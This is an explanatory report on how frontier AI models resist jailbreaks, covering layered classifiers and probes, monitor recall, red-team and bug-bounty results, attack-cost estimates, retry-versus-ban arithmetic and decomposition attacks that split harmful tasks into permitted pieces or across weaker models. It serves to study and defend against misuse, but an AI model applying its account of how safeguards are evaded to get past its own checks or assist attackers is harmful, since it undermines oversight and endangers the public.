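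Anthropic reduced the computation required by using a linear probe, a very simple kind of activation classifier. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. It adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic calculates that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

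In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. The system then averages the two scores. This increases compute use by roughly 1%. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk jailbreak, which was not universal.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the earlier 0.38% to 0.05%. But most of the drop didn't come from the new design, since a retrained version of the old one refused only 0.073%, according to Anthropic's own paper. The new design's lower compute use and greater robustness are better evidence for it. The red-teaming result also calls for some caution, because although nobody in the bounty programme for an intermediate version found a universal jailbreak, experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated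 tools.

### How much gets through

OpenAI measures its monitoring system by recall, the share of harmful cases it flags. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so the monitors missed about one in 19 harmful biology cases and one in five harmful cybersecurity cases.

OpenAI deliberately made the test behind these figures hard, so the share of real cyberattacks that gets through may not be one in five. It used borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't yet seen. The monitor probably catches a larger share of blatant requests, but it may catch a smaller share from an attacker who has studied it. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100%.

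A monitor that misses a fifth of harmful cases can still be useful as one layer among several. Suppose three layers each miss 20% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, meaning that getting past one layer doesn't make a request any more likely to get past the next, the share that passes all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

But a request that fools one layer is often just harder to recognise, and so more likely to fool the next. If the first layer misses 20% and each later layer misses half of what reaches it, the share is

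0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

In this example, about six times as many requests get through when the layers' failures are correlated as when they are independent. An attacker sending random requests from this set would need about 20 tries on average to get one through, instead of about 125. If all three layers missed the same requests, the second and third would add nothing and 20% would get through.

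OpenAI's figures give some indication of how far real checks are from being independent. Its monitor checks both the user's prompt and the model's response. In cybersecurity, the prompt check missed 25.1% of cases and the response check missed 20.2%. If the checks were independent, both would have missed only about 5% of cases. The overall miss rate is 19.4%, so if it counts a case as caught when either check catches it, the prompt check caught almost nothing that the response check had missed. In biology, the response check missed 10.3% and the overall miss rate is 5.2%, close to the example in which each later layer misses half. However, some overlap is expected because both checks belong to the same monitoring system.

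This is why developers try to make their layers fail in different ways. Two safeguards trained on the same examples tend to be weak on the same unfamiliar wordings. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

Combining safeguards that read different inputs can also help. Anthropic compared its probe with two ordinary classifiers that read only the text. All three were trained on similar data, but errors overlapped less between the probe and an ordinary classifier than between the two ordinary classifiers. Combining the probe with one ordinary classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two ordinary ones, and used less compute.

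Anthropic had also measured the effect of adding layers to its 2025 prototype, using a random sample of the prompts that red-teamers had sent. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Each classifier stopped at least three quarters of the attacks that got past the earlier layers. However, many of the prompts were weak. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. A real attacker would also stop trying prompts at random after finding one that worked.

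### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier scores each request, and the developer sets the threshold at which it blocks one. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and Anthropic made this margin much larger than for any earlier model.

With the margin, the classifier may still block a harmful request even if it somewhat underestimates the danger. A jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier will probably unlock something in the margin, which isn't very dangerous. Similarly, if the publisher blocked every question about the last three chapters to protect the murderer's name, a reader who got slightly past the filter might learn where the final scene takes place, but not the murderer's name.

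Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
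| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, with some false alarms |

Some prohibited uses also help defenders. Security teams regularly practise evading their own defences, for example, but Anthropic blocks this because it helps attackers far more. The line between the two dual-use categories is harder to apply. Looking for a software flaw can fall into either one, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. The same search can therefore change category when a competitor's model improves, and the classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

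When a classifier blocks a request, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that this model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. According to Forrester, Anthropic says this fallback happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, so it doesn't show how much some of them lose.

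The safeguards restricted biologists the most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay it for weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out more harmless uses, and biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often in its tests. People could then ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

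*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because of the 30-day retention rule. Programmers had more false alarms during routine coding after Anthropic added a classifier in response to the Amazon report.

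OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the model's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and it lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Access for verified users

A better classifier can't fully solve the problem of high-risk dual use, because the text of a request often doesn't reveal whether it is legitimate. A penetration tester, paid by a company to break into its own systems, may type the same words as a criminal. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and who has authorised it. Developers have therefore started to reserve some abilities for people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

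OpenAI runs one such programme for cybersecurity and another for biology. In the cybersecurity programme, individuals verify their identity and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security to get the defenders' version of Astra, called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required such an exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised attack exercises, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

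Verified users still face limits. On a separate test with a wider range of cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests, even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also continues to monitor verified users' accounts.

Anthropic divides access mainly by offering two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. A programme for life scientists also gives them looser biology safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

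These programmes let a developer keep strict safeguards for the public without denying defenders the abilities those safeguards block. They also give attackers a reason to target verified accounts, because someone who stole one could get help with exploits without a jailbreak. OpenAI counts compromised accounts among the threats it plans for with Astra.

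## Has any frontier model withstood expert testers, and is resistance improving?

By December 2025, no frontier model had withstood testing by the UK AI Security Institute, where Davies's team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers. In 2026, testers found no universal jailbreak for some models in particular tests. Resistance to low-effort and familiar attacks has clearly improved, but it is harder to say how much resistance has improved against experts who know the safeguards well.

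### Hours of expert work

Davies measures resistance by how long his team takes to break a model's safeguards, which he called a rough measure. One model took about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long. The team used an already public attack on the older model, whereas the seven hours presumably included time to develop a new one. If somebody published the new attack, the next person could probably use it in minutes until the developer fixed the weakness.

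The time needed to jailbreak a model also depended on the developer and the subject. Some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes, and others took about five hours. One model took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, so a company can truthfully report strong resistance in biology while users post toxic answers from the same model. Davies thinks this is part of why outsiders find the field hard to follow.

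When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity queries in six hours. That is far less than the 280 or so hours, or seven working weeks, that another fortyfold increase in the next six months would have brought. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings.

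In the UK AISI tests of GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier, OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to the jailbreaks, but the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI had given them the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy, and live feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. With this information, a tester can tell which layer stopped an attack and adjust accordingly. An ordinary attacker sees little more than whether an answer arrives.

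That access helps testers find weaknesses faster, but a patient outsider might eventually find the same ones. It also makes comparisons between companies unfair, because a developer that shows its testers more will tend to get worse results. Four private firms attacked GPT-5.6 with similar access for over a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch.

The testers have also been improving. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and OpenAI notes that its regular red-teamers carry their knowledge from one launch to the next. Six hours of work in 2026 may therefore produce a stronger attack than six hours did in 2024. If so, the times understate how much the safeguards have improved, though real attackers can learn too.

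### The Claude Fable and GPT-6 tests

Anthropic's results look better. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, the company ran a bug bounty, offering to pay outsiders for flaws they reported. Anthropic says participants spent more than 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI also made less progress against Fable 5 than against GPT-5.6, because its attack on Fable 5 didn't work reliably for a complete long task. OpenAI's openness about its internals may explain part of the difference.

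Anthropic published more detail about Fable 5.1, which followed in September. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing it and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task required the testers to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak.

The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced working exploits, but only with help from a weaker model, which supplied the most dangerous steps.

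Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, in which case Fable 5.1 gave the testers no real uplift in the four sessions. If Anthropic is wrong, the testers got useful help with an exploit while staying within the policy, so even a classifier that enforced the policy perfectly wouldn't have stopped them. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would help settle this.

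Other testers had less success. The security firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and couldn't produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

Anthropic also uses its own automated attacker, a language model without refusal training that simulates a human red-teamer. The attacker can call the defended model 400 times to pursue a concrete goal, such as stealing data from a test system. It is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 had.

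Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than saying that no universal jailbreak exists, because Anthropic's draft severity scale also scores how easily attackers could obtain a technique. A technique scores zero on that measure if specialists need months to find it or if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. A universal jailbreak that a contractor found and reported privately might therefore not be rated critical, although Anthropic can raise a rating if it thinks the formula understates the danger.

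OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, also appears harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust, including over longer sequences of steps, and cites internal and external testing. In one of the company's tests, automated attackers converse with the model and change their strategy in response to its answers. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite unlike those used in its training.

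OpenAI ran these tests with the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off, so the results don't show how long an expert would need to break the whole system. The results also become less reliable as the number of attempts grows, because the automated grader can make mistakes. If it wrongly marks one harmless answer in a thousand as harmful, a model that never gave harmful help would still have a 63% chance of failing a test of 1,000 attempts.

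OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade of Fable that November. The tests of Fable 5.1 and the first Astra therefore apply to earlier versions, and changes to a model or its classifiers can introduce new weaknesses as well as fix old ones.

### The price of an attack

Most of these tests covered only one company's models, under rules that the company had helped to set. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is more useful for comparisons because it tested four models with the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how the researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built a toolkit that automatically recombined them. They sent the models several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. For each model,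 they then estimated how much an attacker with this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. An attack that got harmful information from it in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Some of the components came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI thinks a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. The researchers found nothing that broke Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,000, which is about 240 times the $58 for Grok.

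All four models faced the same toolkit, so the low prices can't be due to better attackers. FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found and that other developers are using them. The spread in prices is therefore good evidence that investment in safeguards matters. It also limits what any single company can achieve, since an attacker who fails against Fable 5 can try Grok. How much that helps depends on whether the model that is easier to jailbreak is capable enough for the task.

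The $14,000 figure is less informative about experts. FAR.AI based its prices on a low-effort attacker, and reports that for some models, a person with real expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It also deliberately held some attacks back. Three searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the result depends on the searcher:

| Who searched | What they used | What they found |
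|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Automatic combinations of known techniques | None below an estimated $14,000 |
| OpenAI | Over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search | At least one, which completed 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark before OpenAI's fixes and 0% afterwards |
| UK AISI | Human experts with inside information about the safeguards | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

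The safeguards were not the same in every search. FAR.AI published its results 20 days after the launch, and by then OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. But UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so FAR.AI's failure to find any probably doesn't mean none were left.

The cost of jailbreaking a model also depends on the attacker and the method. If an expert charges $300 an hour and finds a jailbreak in eight hours, it costs $2,400, far less than $14,000. But UK AISI's speed depended on years of practice and on information that OpenAI doesn't give to the public. OpenAI measures the computing used in its own search in hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At a rental price of $1.50 an hour, 700,000 hours would cost about $1 million.

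OpenAI's figures of 10.0% and 0% come from CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known software vulnerabilities. They cover only the best attack the search had found. The fixes stopped that attack completely, but this doesn't show that they stop every attack. Automated attacks have also beaten the strongest classifiers companies had deployed.

### Counting single answers

Other researchers have counted how many forbidden answers they can get by any means. The red-team study *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) used four families of automated attack to turn 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories into hundreds of thousands of attempts against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the researchers concluded that the remaining weaknesses were larger than overall averages suggest.

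With so many attempts, wrongly flagged answers could easily outnumber real jailbreaks. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of 300,000 harmless answers, it would report 3,000 false jailbreaks. Three other models therefore reviewed every apparent success, and the majority view decided the result. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

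This study's result is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Suppose there are 100 forbidden requests and ten attack techniques, each of which works on five requests, with no overlap. Trying every technique on every request will get answers to 50 of them. But each technique works on only 5% of the requests, far below the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak.

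An attacker who needs one particular answer can try all ten techniques and has an even chance of getting it, but an attacker who needs 20 related answers will find that most techniques fail on most of the questions and that no technique works on some of them. The number of requests also affects how alarming a result sounds. If only 2% of the study's requests had succeeded, they would still have produced more than 150 harmful answers.

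The difference in the subjects tested probably adds to the contrast. FAR.AI looked only at weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have concentrated their defences. A list of ten kinds of harm is likely to include some that Anthropic's specialised classifiers don't cover, leaving the model's refusal training as the main defence. Davies's ten-minute jailbreaks also involved subjects that are less heavily defended.

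Tests with known jailbreaks give some evidence that resistance is improving. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, tests new models against a catalogue of jailbreaks that have worked in the past. It found that 130 still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, a fall of more than 90% from the first model to the last.

Old attacks are the easiest to defend against because a developer can train a model or a classifier on them. The fall therefore shows that jailbreaks copied from the internet work much less often than they did, but it doesn't show that inventing a new one has become equally hard. 0DIN called the 11 a baseline and expected the number to rise when more researchers could work on Fable 5.

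### Do smarter models resist better?

Davies recalled that when he entered the field, some people expected models to become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent, because a cleverer model would see what the attacker was doing. Jailbreaks might then stop being a problem without separate work on defences. He tested this expectation with data from a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models in different situations. He compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

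More capable models did tend to be more robust, but the relationship was weak. In a linear fit, scores on GPQA, the measure of capability, accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements instead to companies' deliberate work, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks. He acknowledges that GPQA is a flawed measure, and a comparison across companies can't fully separate the effect of capability from that of investment.

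OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found that it resisted conversational jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 with the other safeguards off. It responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. In UK AISI's hacking tests, it succeeded on 95% of expert-level challenges, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5, and completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, up from two.

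Resistance then rose sharply with the next model, Astra. It refused 91.5% of attacks on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Astra was also much more capable, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness. That explanation fits the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gained capability without becoming noticeably harder to jailbreak.

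Refusing 91.5% of attacks is still not enough without other safeguards. At that rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance against Astra is lower because the classifiers and monitors would also have to fail.

Results from Anthropic's models also show that a more capable model doesn't automatically refuse harmful requests more reliably. Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Those requests were not jailbreaks.

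There is better evidence that the capability gap between attacker and target matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets, with language models acting as human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers suggested that people, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, may eventually become ineffective at jailbreaking much more capable models.

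This is compatible with Davies's weak correlation. If the best human attackers in his competition were still better at this kind of contest than any of the models, a somewhat cleverer model wouldn't have stopped them, and the sharp drop would come later. Greater intelligence also may not help much against jailbreaks that don't depend on outwitting the model. In the role-confusion experiments described earlier, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, because the style of the text mattered more than the argument.

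Attackers can also use recent models to write their attacks, including open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Better models help both attackers and defenders, but developers have a head start because they can use their newest model to attack itself before anyone outside the company has access, then train it on the attacks that work. OpenAI's attacker model, GPT-Red, already produces attacks for training later models.

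In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company releases a powerful model called Agent-3-mini in July 2027. Outside evaluators retrain a copy and find that it could help amateurs make a biological weapon. The scenario describes the released model as "extremely robust to jailbreaks", so terrorists can't get much use out of it while it runs on the company's servers.

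The scenario doesn't explain how the company achieves this, and "extremely robust" doesn't mean impossible to jailbreak. The forecast already looks reasonable for the best-defended models against casual attackers, but robustness against states and other expert attackers would require much more progress than the results for GPT-5.6 showed. Models may become extremely robust to biology jailbreaks before cybersecurity ones, because blocking most advanced biology questions would hurt developers' business less than blocking most advanced programming.

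### What a failed search can show

Testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is stronger evidence that none exists when they would probably have found one. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a model has a universal jailbreak. If the testers would have had a 50% chance of finding it, their failure should lower the observer's confidence to about 82%. If they would have had a 95% chance, it should lower it to 31%.

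Nobody knows these detection rates, but researchers can estimate them roughly by trying the same methods on other models. FAR.AI's toolkit worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its failure against Fable 5 wasn't due to a broken toolkit and is much more meaningful than a failure by one that had never worked. But success against weak safeguards doesn't guarantee a high detection rate against strong ones, which may have only unusual flaws that the toolkit can't find.

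If N independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below 3/N with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3/N would produce N failures in a row only about 5% of the time. For the 6,700 prompts from 10a Labs, the limit is about one success in 2,200. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 similar prompts would almost certainly succeed at least once, so a determined attacker may still be able to break a model that has withstood thousands of attempts.

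The calculation depends on future attacks resembling the tested ones. A new technique may work most of the time even though thousands of old ones failed. A fixed test also becomes less useful once a model does nearly perfectly on it. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's test of whether they recognise harmful cyber requests, but the company doesn't expect them to be perfectly robust and still pays people to attack them.

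A release also exposes a model to far more attackers than any private test. If 10,000 users each spent an hour trying to jailbreak a new model, that would be about ten times the 1,000 hours spent in Fable 5's bug bounty. Most would be less skilled than the paid testers, but they would try different things, and some would share what worked. For example, the prototype of Anthropic's classifiers withstood a bounty programme, but participants in a public challenge found a universal jailbreak for a later version.

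Developers have therefore begun to look for jailbreaks after launch as well. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for outsiders to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and OpenAI planned to run its automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use. They may then find a new jailbreak before a criminal does, or at least fix it soon after somebody reports it.

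## Why is one forbidden answer worth less than a jailbreak that lasts through a long task?

Breaking into a well-defended organisation takes a long series of steps, and one forbidden answer usually helps with only one of them. The attacker has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, learn the layout of the network and reach other machines, often returning to an earlier step when something fails. OpenAI bases its cyber threat model for GPT-5.6 on this observation. A threat model sets out which attackers and attacks the safeguards should stop.

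OpenAI argues that meaningful help with cyberattacks is agentic and takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model does the task worse and "the cost to the attacker increases exponentially". The company therefore focuses on blocking universal jailbreaks and worries less about ones that work for a single task.

The claim about performance is plausible. A jailbreak often disguises what the attacker wants, and a model that misunderstands a request tends to give a less useful answer. Small losses in accuracy add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If jailbreaking lowers its accuracy to 98%, the chance falls to 13%. Agents can correct many of their own mistakes, so the real loss would be smaller.

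The claim about exponential cost depends on what happens to the attacker after a block.

### A task of 100 steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the safeguards let each one through with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If any block ends the run, the chance of finishing is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003, or about 0.003%.

The attacker would need about 38,000 runs on average to finish the task once. Every 22 extra steps would multiply that number by about ten, so the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the task.

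But if the attacker can retry a blocked step, each step takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 111 attempts. A 200-step task would take about 222. The safeguards are as strict as before, but they add only 11% to the attacker's work.

Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes, because a block sometimes leads to a ban. Let p be the probability that a step gets through, and b the probability that a block costs the attacker the account. On each attempt, the step gets through with probability p, the attacker loses the account with probability (1 − p)b, or nothing changes and the attacker tries again. Retries don't affect whether success or a ban is more likely to come first, so the chance of eventually getting through one step is p/(p + (1 − p)b). For n steps, the chance of finishing before a ban is

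(p / (p + (1 − p)b))^n.

With p = 0.9 and n = 100, this gives:

| Chance that a block leads to a ban (b) | Chance of finishing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0.003% |

A developer can lower the attacker's chance about as much by blocking more attempts as by banning more often. If b stays at 1% but the safeguards block half of all attempts instead of a tenth, the attacker's chance falls from 89% to 37%. Raising b to 10% while still blocking a tenth of attempts lowers it to 33%.

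The attacker's effort therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task only if a block forces them to start over. A ban may not do that, because the attacker may have saved the agent's code and notes and be able to continue from a new account. In the example, 100 steps lead to about 11 blocks on average, so even if every block closed an account, the attacker would need only about 11 replacements, not 38,000 fresh starts. To make bans a real obstacle, the developer has to check identities or recognise the same attacker on a new account.

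OpenAI's thresholds for restricting or banning accounts vary between products and change over time, so an outsider can't put a value on b.

The example also treats all steps alike, but much of a real intrusion looks like ordinary programming or system administration. If only three of the 100 steps look harmful, and each has a 90% chance of getting through, the attacker has a 73% chance of finishing without being blocked. But if the safeguards always block a step the attacker can't do without, retrying won't help. An attacker's chances may therefore depend more on a few conspicuous steps than on the length of the task.

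### One technique for every step

A universal jailbreak removes most of this obstacle, because the attacker finds one technique and uses it at every step. If the technique gets each step past the safeguards 99.9% of the time, the attacker has about a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps, even if a single block ends the run.

A universal jailbreak also saves a lot of labour. If an expert needs eight hours to develop a jailbreak, developing a separate one for each of 100 steps would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. One universal jailbreak would take eight hours, and the attacker could reuse it on later tasks until the model's developer fixed it.

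A universal jailbreak may not hurt performance much either. When nothing blocked it, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

An attacker, though, needs a technique that covers every conspicuous step of one task, and it doesn't have to work on anything else. The jailbreak that Trajectory Labs found for exploiting Firefox was narrow but covered a demanding task. Conversely, a technique that works on many separate questions may fail after a few steps of an agent's work. OpenAI allowed for this when testing GPT-5.6. Outside testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on several examples, and OpenAI then tried those on longer hacking benchmarks. It gave the highest priority to blocking jailbreaks that worked through a long agentic task.

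By September 2026, OpenAI had widened its threat model. For GPT-6 Astra, it assesses cyber risk across a whole operation or campaign. It still prioritizes broadly reusable jailbreaks, but it also covers any task-specific failure that enables "a consequential step" towards severe harm. This improves on the earlier argument because a skilled group may be able to do all but one step of an attack without a jailbreak, and would then need only a narrow jailbreak for that step.

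### Splitting the task into harmless pieces

An attacker who uses decomposition tries to work out what they want from answers the model is allowed to give. A reader who wants to know the murderer's name could ask the publisher's model which characters are left-handed, who had a key to the library and which train the doctor caught. The publisher might allow all these questions because readers also ask them innocently, but together the answers may leave only one suspect.

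Glukhov's group suggested decomposition as a way around filters in 2023, and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) formalized it. The paper distinguishes a "security adversary", who wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to learn something forbidden, even if no single output is forbidden. A typical jailbreaker is a security adversary and either succeeds or fails, while the reader with the innocent questions is an inferential adversary and can succeed by degrees.

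Glukhov and colleagues measure that success by how much more confident the attacker becomes in the right answer. The leakage is

(confidence after) × log(confidence after / confidence before).

If the reader begins with four equally likely suspects and ends up 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. Multiplying by the final confidence keeps the leakage small when the reader is still far from sure. Confidence grows ninefold when it rises from 0.1% to 0.9% or from 10% to 90%, but the leakage is about 0.02 in the first case and 1.98 in the second.

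The researchers prove that if no single interaction leaks more than ε on average, k interactions in separate conversations leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. In the simplest case that term is zero, so 100 answers can leak up to 100 times the limit for one. To keep the total at or below 0.1, a developer would have to limit each answer to 0.001.

One way to do that is to withhold answers at random. If the worst question could leak 0.05, the developer could answer only one in 50 questions, because 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. Honest users would also lose 98% of their answers. Any safeguard that meets such a leakage limit also limits what honest users can learn, and the limit is tightest when they need the same knowledge as an attacker, as a toxicologist and a poisoner may.

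Nobody could calculate these limits for a real frontier model, because they cover every possible question and many possible states of the attacker's knowledge. The theorem also assumes a safeguard that judges each conversation separately, so a developer who can connect the conversations has more options.

### How well does splitting work?

Glukhov and colleagues compared decomposition with an automated jailbreak method, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. Small models attacked a larger one protected by a filter. Decomposition leaked more information in all four comparisons, and statistically significantly more in three. With one of the attacking models, decomposition's leakage score on the biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak method. It also set off the filter less often, averaging about 0.3 times per attack compared with 1.15.

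An attacker can also divide the pieces among several models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many malicious tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but malicious part. A frontier model will do the difficult part without a jailbreak, and a weak model with poor safeguards can do the rest. In a test of writing deliberately insecure code, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone.

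That was the largest gain in the experiment. The open-weight Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time by itself and 50% with help from Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. How much the frontier model helped therefore depended heavily on which model the attacker already had. All these models are old now, and GPT-4 judged the results, but the division of labour is still relevant. In the four sessions in which Trajectory Labs got working exploits with Fable 5.1's help, a weaker model supplied the most dangerous steps.

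Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wanted to measure uplift more carefully. They noticed that weak models could already solve most existing tests of misuse, so success on those tests said little about what a frontier model adds. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology that a safety-trained model refused, weak models usually got wrong, and strong models without such safeguards agreed on. They then compared four jailbreak methods with two versions of decomposition. The table gives the share of questions the attacker answered correctly, with the best result for each approach:

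| Model attacked | Asking directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

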